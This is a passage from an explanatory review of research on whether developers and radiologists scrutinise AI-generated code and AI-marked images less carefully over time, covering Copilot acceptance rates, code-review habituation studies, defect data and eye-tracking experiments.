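In these sessions, the ten programmers who had used Copilot before accepted 37.6% of suggestions on average, compared with 29.3% for the eleven newcomers. But individuals varied so much that Mozannar and colleagues draw no conclusion from the difference.

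### GitHub's figures for the first six months

Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023) analysed the logs of 934,533 Copilot users in *Sea Change in Software Development*. Users accepted 28.9% of suggestions in their first three months and 32.1% in the next three, with the rate approaching 34% in the sixth month (ITPro, *GitHub: 30% of Copilot coding suggestions are accepted*).

Acceptance rates didn't rise only because people who disliked Copilot quit, leaving more accepting users behind. Dohmke and colleagues also estimated how the number of accepted suggestions changed with each day since a person's first use, for a given number of suggestions shown. The increase remained when they added individual fixed effects, which compare each user only with themselves.

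But the tool may have improved over the same months. Dohmke and colleagues say elsewhere in the report that Copilot's contribution grows with product improvements as well as learning. They interpret the rise mainly as developers trusting the tool more and using it better, and they treat acceptance as a sign of productivity. GitHub sells Copilot, so it had a reason to prefer this interpretation.

Developers with more domain expertise tended to accept a smaller share of suggestions. Dohmke and colleagues divided users into fifths by how active they had been on GitHub before using Copilot. The least active fifth accepted 31.9% of suggestions and the most active 26.2%. The more active developers may have been more critical, or their code may have been harder for Copilot to predict.

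### Several ways to get from 29% to 34%

A simple formula shows how much the acceptance rate leaves out. Let q be the share of suggestions that are correct, h the share of correct suggestions that the user accepts, and m the share of wrong suggestions that the user accepts. Out of all suggestions, the user accepts q × h that are correct and (1 − q) × m that are wrong, so the acceptance rate is

A = q × h + (1 − q) × m.

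The share of accepted code that is wrong is (1 − q) × m / A. In signal detection theory, h is the hit rate and m is the false alarm rate.

Suppose 40% of suggestions are correct, and a user accepts 65% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Then A is 0.26 + 0.03, or 29%, close to GitHub's figure for the first three months. Each change in the table raises A to 34%. The values of q, h and m are invented, because GitHub's report doesn't give them.

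| What changes | q | h | m | Accepted suggestions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (A = 29%) | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 10% |
| More of the suggestions are correct | 0.483 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 8% |
| The user accepts more of the correct ones | 0.40 | 0.775 | 0.05 | 9% |
| The user needs less evidence to accept any suggestion | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 14% |
| The user accepts more of the wrong ones | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.133 | 24% |

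For every 1,000 suggestions shown, 26 wrong ones end up in the code if the tool improves, compared with 80 if the user stops noticing errors. The acceptance rate in GitHub's logs would be 34% in both cases.

The user's sensitivity, d′, stays at about 2.0 when they need less evidence to accept a suggestion. In the last row it falls to 1.5, as we would expect if the user had stopped reading closely.

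Measuring m requires suggestions that researchers know are wrong. A company could plant a few among the ordinary ones, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its study of approval prompts. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) similarly mixes attention checks into the code completions that students see. It also separately logs whether a student edits or deletes a suggestion immediately after accepting it.

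### Rates that stayed flat or rose for other reasons

The acceptance rate doesn't rise everywhere. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (Nettur, Karpurapu and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study by Bakal and colleagues of more than 400 developers at ZoomInfo, who accepted a consistent 33% of suggestions and 20% of suggested lines. It also reports a rate of about 30% for developers at the consulting firm Accenture.

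An average acceptance rate can also change because people are doing different work. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) notes that acceptance at ZoomInfo varied between programming languages. Suppose a developer accepts 40% of suggestions in one language and 20% in another. If the first language goes from 45% to 70% of the suggestions they see, their overall rate rises from 29% to 34%, even though their rate in each language stays the same.

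*Intuition to Evidence* (Kumar, Khare and colleagues, 2025) reports a much steeper rise. A company with 300 engineers introduced its own coding assistant in March 2025, and by August the acceptance rate had risen from 4.7% to 38.0%. Over the same months, the number of users grew from 10 to 250, and the code generated each month grew from 3,000 lines to 2.26 million. The 4.7% rate therefore comes from a handful of people trying out a new tool.

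The tool and the way people used it were also changing. Suggestions initially took two to three seconds to appear, and the company had to cut this to under half a second. In chat mode, engineers copied code from a conversation, which the company logged as copying. In act mode, the assistant proposed changes to their files, which they could accept. Copying peaked at 21% in May and then settled at around 10–12%, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to a move from chat mode to act mode. Engineers who made that move would have started accepting code they had previously copied, so their acceptance rate could rise without any change in how they checked it.

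After the initial rise, acceptance stayed between 35% and 38% while the amount of generated code rose sharply. If engineers had been checking less and less carefully and nothing else had changed, the rate should have kept rising. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the quality of the code was stable, but the formula doesn't support this either, because a fall in q could have cancelled out a rise in m.

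Jiang and colleagues come closer to testing whether repeated use itself matters. They compared accepted and rejected suggestions in a log of about 66,000 from 113 developers over six months. Developers who had accepted a larger share of earlier suggestions were more likely to accept a new one. But the number of suggestions a developer had seen in the previous 7, 30 or 60 days made no significant difference. This counts against the idea that exposure alone makes people accept more, though 60 days is short compared with years of use, and a developer who sees many suggestions in a week may still be new to the tool.

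Jiang and colleagues suggest that satisfaction leads to trust and further acceptance. But some developers may accept more than others from the start, which would also make past acceptance a good predictor of future acceptance.

Their study also shows that updates can lower the acceptance rate. Developers accepted fewer suggestions in newer versions of the coding environment, which generally came with newer versions of the model. The company attributes this to software libraries that kept changing while the model had learned from older code, so its suggestions fitted less well. Developers who kept accepting the same share of these worse suggestions would let more errors through.

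### Work experience and coding agents

Coding agents write much larger pieces of code than completion tools, and people with more work experience seem to accept more of that code. This finding comes from a 2025 study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, which covers 1,000 organisations that use Cursor, an AI coding platform. The study included usage data from 86,665 developers, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* An additional 6.6 years of work experience was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate for code from Cursor's agent, even after Sarkar accounted for people's roles, sectors and seniority. Less experienced workers accepted more of the autocomplete suggestions, as in GitHub's data.

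Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern at their company. Junior engineers accepted 29.0% of the code they generated, mid-level engineers 33.1% and senior engineers 34.3%. The senior figure is based on only about 11,000 generated lines, compared with 278,000 for the mid-level group.

In both cases, experience means domain expertise or seniority, not time spent with the tool. Experienced developers may accept more because they give clearer instructions, which raises q. Sarkar's data support this, because people with more experience were more likely to ask the agent for a plan before it wrote code, and people who planned first had higher acceptance rates. Experienced developers may also choose tasks they know an agent can handle. Or they may recognise correct code more easily and reject less of it by mistake, which raises h.

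They could also be less careful. A developer with 20 years of experience may feel confident enough to skim, or may have too many other duties to read everything. Either would raise m. Better planning doesn't rule this out, since a developer can write excellent instructions and still barely look at the result.

Sarkar's study also found that designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did. Designers probably weren't better at evaluating code, which makes it harder to treat high acceptance as a sign of good judgement. They may have asked for simpler things, or judged the result by how it looked on the screen.

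Following the same developers over time would bring another problem, because their tasks change. Melas-Kyriazi, in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, describes later research by Cursor and Sarkar at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, when two much stronger models came out. Developers sent 22% more low-complexity messages to the AI and 68% more high-complexity ones. They first used the new models for more of the same kind of work, and most of the growth in complex requests came in the last six weeks.

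If users check less while their requests get harder, the acceptance rate can stay the same. In the earlier example, suppose that harder tasks reduce the share of correct suggestions from 40% to 30%, and that the user now accepts 13.6% of the wrong ones instead of 5%. The acceptance rate is still 29%, but the share of accepted suggestions that are wrong rises from a tenth to a third.

### Edits and deletions after acceptance

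Developers discard much of what they accept. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) tracked accepted completions from 1,141 developers who used an extension for a popular code editor. Within 15 minutes, developers had abandoned 31% of the completions. In 21% of cases, the first edit removed the entire completion. If the 31% applied to GitHub's users, a 34% acceptance rate would mean they kept fewer than a quarter of the suggestions they saw. That figure may not apply to them, because Liang and colleagues could use data from only about a quarter of the developers they started with.

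Developers also do a lot of rework on larger AI edits. Liang and colleagues cite Nam and colleagues (2025), who studied about 1,000 Google developers and found that they directly edited the code 62% of the time after accepting a change they had asked for in words. They also cite Baumann and colleagues (2026), who found that developers kept 44% of the agent-written code across 18,000 sessions with coding agents. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers using Cursor accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations and spent 9% of their time cleaning up its code.

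These numbers make it unlikely that developers generally accept code without looking at it again. But an edit isn't necessarily a correction. When Liang and colleagues classified the edits, 56% changed what the code did, for example by adding a new method, and 14% improved its quality, which includes fixing syntax errors and adding comments. Many developers were probably building on the code. A lack of edits also doesn't show that nobody checked, because someone who reads correct code carefully has no reason to change it.

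One sign that experienced users check less would be that they edit and delete less as the months pass. The closest evidence is *Evolving with AI* (2026), which analyses logs from JetBrains programming software from October 2022 to October 2024. It compares 400 people who used the company's AI assistant every month from April 2024 with 400 who never used it. Monthly deletions, including backspaces and undos, grew by about 102 each month among the AI users and by 7.6 among the others.

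The AI users don't appear to have stopped reworking their code. However, the logs don't distinguish deleted AI code from a developer's own typing errors, and the AI users may have been changing in other ways. In a separate survey of 62 developers for the same study, 61% said their reliance on AI tools had increased since they adopted them, and 15% said it had decreased. Developers who rely on a tool more may well delete more of its code simply because they ask for more.

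### Reverted code

Sarkar's 2025 study found that after Cursor made its agent the default way to generate code, organisations merged 39% more changes each week relative to a comparison group. The share of changes they reverted, or undid, over the next six months did not change significantly. One might expect that share to rise if developers were letting more errors through. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) adds that the share of bug fixes fell.

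This is some evidence against a large drop in quality, but the analysis compared only 24 organisations with 8 others, so it could easily have missed a small one. The share of bug fixes can also fall because teams are adding many more new features. More importantly, a team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem. If developers check less both before and after merging, more errors can get into the code while the revert rate stays flat.

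How long code lasts has the same weakness. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of merged code in 215 open-source projects. Code attributed to AI agents wasn't modified sooner than human code. When each pull request counted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.83, meaning that at any given time, developers changed the remaining agent-written lines at a 17% lower rate than the remaining human-written ones. The result depended on the agent, the merge date and the method of comparison. A follow-up is titled *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code: How Measurement Choices Decide the Verdict* (2026).

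The original study responded to a report by the analytics company GitClear, which had found that, as AI assistance spread, developers were changing more code within two weeks of writing it. Early changes could mean that the code was bad, or that people were reading it and fixing problems. Code may also go unchanged either because it is excellent or because nobody has read it.

Automatic tools can find some problems that people haven't noticed. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that didn't. The projects that adopted it sped up only temporarily, but had lasting increases in code complexity and in warnings from static analysis, which scans code for likely defects without running it. Many such warnings concern code that still works, so a team might never revert it.

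## How reviewers of AI-written code change over months

Code review leaves a fuller record than a log of accepted suggestions, which shows little more than whether someone pressed a key. When a coding agent opens a pull request, a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment, and the hosting site keeps the comments and times. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu and colleagues used these records from GitHub to study whether people become easier to satisfy as they review more code from agents. They found that reviewers did approve more as they gained experience. They think habituation is the most likely reason, but their data support this explanation much less strongly than the rise itself.

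### The same people, earlier and later

The reviews date from January to July 2025 and come from public projects with at least 100 stars, which are GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The 400 reviewers submitted 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 each. When each person's reviews were split into an earlier and a later half, approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. In the later half, 52% of reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often and 20% didn't change. The average shift was small, at a quarter of a standard deviation, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

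Yu and colleagues also divided each person's reviews into ten stages. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first stage to 42.4% in the last. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) reanalysed these reviews in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* and got almost the same figures for the stages, but they included only the 173 people with at least 20 reviews. The larger gap may therefore describe frequent reviewers better than typical ones.

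Reviewers also wrote less. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first decile to 0.79 in the last, and word counts fell from 18.6 to 13.5. The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half. Yu and colleagues infer that pull requests waited longer in a queue and then got less active inspection.

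### What the controls rule out

Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of updates to the agents. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a model that predicted approval from the number of reviews the person had already done and the date. The coefficient for experience averaged +0.11 and was positive for 65% of reviewers. The coefficient for the date averaged −0.007 and was positive for 46%. These results favour experience, but only weakly. A typical reviewer made 17 decisions, and the two predictors rise together, so there is little data for separating their effects in each model.

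The median number of changed lines stayed flat, so the size of the changes doesn't explain the trend. But size is a poor guide to quality, since a 50-line change can contain five errors or none.

The next analysis covered 108 people who had reviewed code from more than one agent. Among those who had reviewed an agent's code at least five times, the approval rate rose by 9.8 percentage points for Copilot, 9.4 for Codex and 8.7 for Devin. Yu and colleagues take the similar rises as a sign that the reviewers had changed, because an improvement in one agent would have raised only that agent's approval rate. The changes varied more among all repeat reviewers, with rises of 9.1 points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and a fall of 1.4 for Cursor. Of these, only the Copilot figure is clearly different from zero.

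Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' code in 30.7% of reviews and human-written code in 37.8%. By June, the approval rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 percentage points below the rate for agents' code. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* more cautiously describes the trend for human-written code as having no clear direction. Either way, reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code.

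Even with these controls, Yu and colleagues can't rule out that reviewers approved more AI-written code because the code improved, since they had no measure of code quality. If all the main agents wrote better code in June than in January, reviewers would rightly approve more of it. The increase would appear for several agents and for changes of the same size, while reviewers treated human-written code as before. Only the comparison of experience with the date counts against this explanation, and it is the weakest of the four checks.

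### Where the extra approvals came from

| Outcome of the review | First decile | Last decile | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% | +14.5 |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | −5.6 |
| Commented only | 60.9% | 52.0% | −8.9 |

The data have only these three outcomes, so the last row follows from the other two. About 9 of the 14.5 points came from a fall in reviews that neither approved nor blocked anything.

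The approval rate is the share of reviews that are approvals, and one pull request can receive several reviews, so the rate can rise without reviewers becoming less careful. Suppose a reviewer comments twice on an agent's pull request, gets a correction each time and then approves it. The approval rate is one in three. If a later pull request needs only one correction, the rate is one in two, even though the reviewer was equally careful with both. A fall in requests for changes is more worrying, but it would also happen if the agent made fewer serious mistakes.

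The main evidence for habituation is that reviewers whose approval rate rose more also tended to cut their comments more, with a correlation of −0.556. Yu and colleagues argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But reviewers usually have less to say about a change they approve than one they want fixed, so part of the correlation would appear even if they inspected the code just as closely.

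The decile figures suggest that the growing share of approvals could explain most of the fall in comments per review. Suppose, as an extreme case, that approving reviews never contain comments. The other reviews in the first decile would then average 1.4 comments. If that average never changed, the growing share of approvals alone would lower the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, nearly the whole fall to 0.79. If approving reviews instead averaged 0.3 comments, the shift would explain about two thirds of the fall. Comparing early approvals with late approvals would be a better test, but Yu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

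They do report that reviewers whose approval rate stayed about the same wrote 0.10 more comments per review than before. If repetition reduced everyone's attention, these reviewers should also have commented less.

The comments themselves didn't get worse by the measures in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*. Their average length was 17.6 words in the first decile and 17.5 in the last, and they were about as likely to contain a question, code or a call for action. The subjects each person commented on did change, but in different ways for different people. This could be a sign of habituation, as Yu, Liu and Zhang suggest, or of people moving on to different work.

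Comments also don't capture all the checking reviewers do. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight review activities by how much time they took. For AI-written changes, running the code or trying it out moved up by about one place on average, and writing feedback moved down by 0.8 places. Someone who tests the code and finds no fault may leave only an approval. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 125 of 200 responses from reviewers described deeper checks of AI-written changes. One reviewer wrote, "I stopped glancing over boilerplate and test additions". These are self-reports, though, not records of what reviewers did.

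### Delay is not reading time

The 3.9 and 13.5 hours measure the time from when a pull request opens to when the review arrives, so they don't show how long anyone spent reading. A reviewer who waits overnight and then reads for five minutes is recorded as taking many hours. The figures may also include time before the code was finished. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, points out that a pull request can open before it is ready for review, so the wait for approval includes some of the time spent writing the code.

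A growing backlog is still a plausible reason for the delay, and it may well make people hurry. But delay and approval were almost uncorrelated (0.08) in the data from Yu and colleagues, which include no measure of active inspection.

### Fewer merges without review

Other GitHub records show the opposite trend. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the full pull-request histories of 2,860 public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had no recorded human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for human-written code. Agarwal and colleagues note that this conflicts with the evidence of habituation.

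The two findings can both be true. The data from Yu and colleagues end in July 2025, just as most of this improvement was beginning. The data also cover only changes that were reviewed. Suppose a maintainer used to merge simple agent changes without review but now looks at each one and formally approves it. The approval rate would rise and comments per review would fall, which would look like habituation even though the maintainer was checking more code.

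More reviews don't necessarily mean more independent scrutiny. On average across projects, the author was the only human to examine the change in 40.1% of agents' pull requests and 21.5% of human-written ones. For agents' code, the "author" is typically the person who set the agent to work. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this person is an independent reviewer if the agent is the real author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent is just a tool. Independent review is more common for agents' code than for human-written code under the first view, and less common under the second.

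*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) finds that submitters merged 77.5% of accepted agent pull requests themselves, compared with 57.6% of human-written ones. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) notes that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving any record of it.

The median time to merge an agent's pull request also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, according to Agarwal and colleagues. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) shows that merge times fall into two groups, with 57.7% of merged agent pull requests merged within six minutes, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. If fewer pull requests are merged within minutes, the overall median can jump from the fast group to the slow one, even if reviewers are no more thorough and each review takes no longer than before.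 *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), by contrast, finds that merge times and comment counts for agents' pull requests stayed largely stable from quarter to quarter.

### The same attention spread over more code

Public projects rarely have production targets, but the software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) had one. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

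| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share without a written comment rose from about 56% to 69%, so the average pull request probably received less scrutiny.

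It is much less clear whether the average reviewer checked less, because reviewers did at least as much visible work as before and had far more code to cover. For every 100 pull requests the company had once handled, it now handled 310, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. People commented on about 65 of those 310, compared with 39 of the original 100. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but roughly twice as many approvals came without comment.

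Reviewers also didn't seem to take AI-written code less seriously than other code. The study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Pull requests the company had labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the end of the process. The comparison is limited because the company decided which changes to label, and by the end about 90% had the label. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically, so part of the fall in human review resulted from a management decision.

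Workload could also explain the findings of Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They compared reviews from early 2024 with those from the nine months to June 2026 in open-source projects from 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. Reviewers still looked at about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, but human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level for these changes and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use.

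Bodkin and colleagues see this as a possible sign of reduced attention. The amount of code also matters, because the median regular contributor submitted 183% more of it, and the same number of comments spread over that much more code would be 35% as many per line. There was also a fall for changes without detectable AI use, which makes it less likely that reviewers were becoming used to AI code specifically, though some of those changes probably contained unlabelled AI code.

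Reviewers' workload could keep growing. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that interactive coding agents raise the lines of code a developer produces by 741% and the number of pull requests by 65%. If both figures hold for the same developers, the average pull request is about five times as long as before. Demirer and colleagues regard human review as one of the bottlenecks but don't measure it directly.

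### Whether more defects get through

If reviewers are missing more errors, defects should eventually increase. The ideal data would link each defect to the person who approved the code and to the number of reviews that person had done, but the available records only count defects for whole companies or groups of teams.

The most alarming numbers come from Faros, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses two years of data from 22,000 developers. It reports that median review time has grown fivefold, 31% more pull requests merge without any review, bugs per developer are up 54%, and incidents per pull request have more than tripled.

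*Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026), repeats the vendor Faros' review-time figure as an increase of 441%, though it grades vendor publications in general as weak evidence. In Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?*, the figure describes the change from low to high AI adoption, so it doesn't compare a reviewer's first months with later ones. Faros blames the slowdown on overloaded reviewers.

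Bugs per developer will rise if each developer produces more code, so bugs per pull request is a fairer measure. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports a 28% rise in bugs per pull request. But pull requests were also 51% larger, so if the two averages describe the same changes, there were about 15% fewer bugs per line. Size alone can't account for a tripling of incidents per pull request. The increase in incidents could reflect weaker review, but also worse code, riskier changes or better reporting.

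The independent study by He and colleagues found no such deterioration. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work stayed flat or fell slightly, even as human review became thinner. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature. Counts of reverts and quick fixes can miss problems that develop slowly. By April 2026, developers' use of AI was associated with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall but 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests. He and colleagues had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old defects or new ones.

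## What eye-tracking and viewing times show

GitHub's records show what reviewers wrote and when they approved a change, but not whether they read the code first. An eye tracker can show which parts of a screen a person looked at and for how long. Programmers have taken part in several eye-tracking studies, and radiologists in many more. Most of the recent studies compare people working with and without AI. They don't test whether people look less carefully after months with the same tool, but they show how less careful checking could appear in eye movements.

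### From eye movements to a measure of scrutiny

A tracker below Alex's screen could record where his eyes point 60 times a second while he reads the assistant's answer about returned products. Researchers divide the screen into areas of interest, such as the assistant's explanation, its code and the table of orders. They count a fixation whenever his eyes rest on one spot for long enough. The quick jumps between fixations are saccades. If Alex spends no time looking at the table (a dwell time of zero), he probably hasn't compared the answer with it.

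For medical images, researchers also measure coverage, the share of the image a person looked at. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so the result depends on how much of the area around that centre the researchers count. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues) counts everything within 2.5 degrees of a fixation. By this measure, radiologists reading mammograms without AI covered about 11% of the breast. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) divides the lungs into small squares and counts those the gaze path crosses. Its three radiologists typically covered between 47% and 68% without AI. Because the definitions differ so much, coverage is useful mainly for comparisons within a study.

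The minimum length of a fixation also varies. It is 200 milliseconds in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) and 100 in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, 2026). Trackers also sometimes fail to record the eyes, for example when someone looks down at their hands. Matsumoto and colleagues accepted any recording that captured more than half of the gaze samples, so a dwell time of zero could mean that the tracker missed a glance.

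### Short looks from skill and from neglect

Expert radiologists can correctly identify an abnormal image within about a quarter of a second, according to *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*, a review of eye-tracking in radiology. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* adds that viewing times are generally shorter for correct decisions. Among programmers, a study of 207 people described in *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) found that novices looked at code longer than experts did. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) calls the evidence on programmers mixed, because experts made more fixations in some tasks. A professional whose viewing time falls over a year may simply have become better at the job.

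People also finish sooner when they have less to type. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) had eight radiologists and medical students report on the same 35 chest X-rays in three ways. They took an average of 88 seconds per image when writing freely, 37 seconds with an empty template and 25 seconds with a template the AI had already filled in. Their reports were most accurate with the AI's help. The empty template accounts for most of the fall from 88 to 25 seconds, so the fall alone doesn't show that they scrutinised the images less. Their eye movements didn't differ significantly between the empty template and the one the AI had filled in.

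Even without AI or a new template, people speed up during a session. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalysed six older studies of people reading medical images without AI. Time per case fell by 9–23% over a session. Over sessions of 27 mammograms, the share of cancers that readers caught rose by 15 percentage points, and they cleared more of the women without cancer. Over 100 chest CT scans, the share of abnormal scans that readers caught fell by 41 points. Readers got faster in both cases, so speed alone doesn't show whether they were learning or losing concentration.

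Researchers can distinguish skill from neglect by including errors whose location they know. They need many of them, because anyone can miss one.

| Time spent on the relevant evidence | The person catches the error | The person misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Probably skill | Too hasty a look, or an error that was hard to recognise |
| Long | A slow but effective check | The person looked without noticing, or noticed and judged wrongly |
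| None | Luck, or knowledge from elsewhere | Neglect |

### Programmers and Copilot's code

The early programming studies took place when AI coding assistants were still new to most people. In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) asked 21 computer science students to program the game Minesweeper. They worked for 20 minutes each with Copilot and with a human partner, with whom they took turns typing and watching. The recordings of 15 students were good enough to analyse. On average, these students looked at each token (a word or symbol in the code) for 585 milliseconds with Copilot, compared with 696 milliseconds when they typed with a human partner and 664 when they watched. Al Madi also saw some students accept suggestions with little or no inspection.

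This is some evidence that Copilot's code got less attention, but the students also had more code to read. In the same time, they produced about 19 lines with Copilot, 11 when typing with a partner and 15 when watching one. If the lines were similar in length and the students looked at all of them, they spent more total time reading code with Copilot, but less on each part. The figures also include code the students typed themselves. Al Madi planted no errors, so the study can't show whether the shorter looks were too short to catch mistakes.

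For *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts that led Copilot to produce faulty Java code, including a zoo program that gave a lion feathers. Twenty-eight people from a university community then tried to find and fix 12 bugs. The 14 who knew that Copilot had written the code fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the other 14, of whom 11 never realised that an AI had written it. The people who knew also searched more and found the work more demanding.

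Participants often looked back and forth between the code and the comments containing the prompts, apparently to compare what Copilot had produced with the request. But the ratio of time spent looking at code to time spent looking at comments correlated only weakly with fixing bugs (about 0.10), which could easily be due to chance. Tang and colleagues told all participants to look for bugs, so the results may not apply to everyday work.

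### Professionals and code with an AI label

Khojah and colleagues had 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations each review four short Python files. The practitioners had an average of seven years' experience. Humans had written all the code before AI assistants became available, but some segments were labelled as the work of an invented AI tool. The same segment had this label for some reviewers and not for others, so differences between AI and human code can't explain the results.

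The reviewers spent longer on code they believed an AI had written. They spent about 5 seconds more on a six-line segment that usually took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds more (60%) on a more complex 25-line segment. Their saccades stayed about the same length, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as a sign that the reviewers read just as thoroughly but took longer. The order of the files made no clear difference, so there was no sign that attention faded during the hour-long session.

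Reviewers may have spent some of the extra time reading the prompt, which was part of the label. Fourteen said they used the prompt to understand or check the code. The labelled code also had coloured highlighting, which could attract attention whatever the label said. The researchers inserted faults in the files but didn't score whether reviewers found them, so the study doesn't show that looking longer led to better reviews.

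People can misjudge their own checking. Twenty of the 32 reviewers said the label hadn't changed how they reviewed, but they still tended to give the labelled segments some extra attention. One test manager claimed to pay little attention to AI-written code unless there was time to spare, but looked at it for longer than at other code. Survey respondents may therefore understate their checking as well as exaggerate it.

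Khojah and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers looked less at code and more at its tests when they believed a machine had written the code. If the researchers had tracked only the time spent on code, they might have concluded that reviewers were checking less.

### What radiologists look at when an AI marks the image

AI systems for radiology often mark suspicious areas on the image. Gommers and colleagues asked 12 breast radiologists to read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, with and without such a system. With AI, the radiologists looked at the suspicious area for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, but covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. Their total reading time hardly changed. They were also better at telling cancers from healthy breasts when they used AI. The chance that they would rate a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious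 than a randomly chosen healthy case rose from 93% to 97%.

In comments quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Gommers and colleagues say the radiologists examined images "less comprehensively" but spent more time on relevant areas. This makes sense when the AI marks the right places, but a radiologist may overlook a tumour that the AI hasn't marked.

Matsumoto and colleagues got a different result with chest X-rays. When boxes correctly marked a possible tumour, three radiologists found it 1.3 seconds sooner and looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer. Their gaze also covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, and they spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image. The boxes didn't stop them from looking at the rest of the image and may have led them to look at more of it.

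But one of the three relied heavily on the boxes. On 12 images with a tumour that no box marked, this radiologist was right 8 times when working without boxes and only twice when the set was shown with boxes. The same radiologist spent slightly longer on the correctly marked images when the boxes were visible, a median of 5.2 seconds instead of 4.4. The other two did no worse on the 12 unmarked images when the set was shown with boxes. This is one person and a small set of images, but it shows that someone can spend longer on images and still rely too much on the AI.

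### Mammograms in 13 seconds instead of 21

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) timed mammogram readings with a stopwatch. Three radiologists shared the readings of 758 women's mammograms, with two reading each case, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The average reading time fell 38%, from 21 seconds to 13. Timing stopped when the radiologist decided whether to flag the case, so these figures exclude the time for writing a report.

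| Result after both readings and discussion | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught (sensitivity) | 307 of 379 (81%) | 284 of 379 (75%) |
| Healthy women cleared (specificity) | 255 of 379 (67%) | 326 of 379 (86%) |

With AI, the radiologists missed 23 more cancers but recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Signal detection theory helps to interpret this mixed result, using the shares of women with cancer and of healthy women whom they recalled. Their d′, which measures how well they told the two groups apart, rose from 1.33 to 1.75. Their criterion also rose, from −0.22 to +0.20, which means that they wanted more evidence before recalling anyone.

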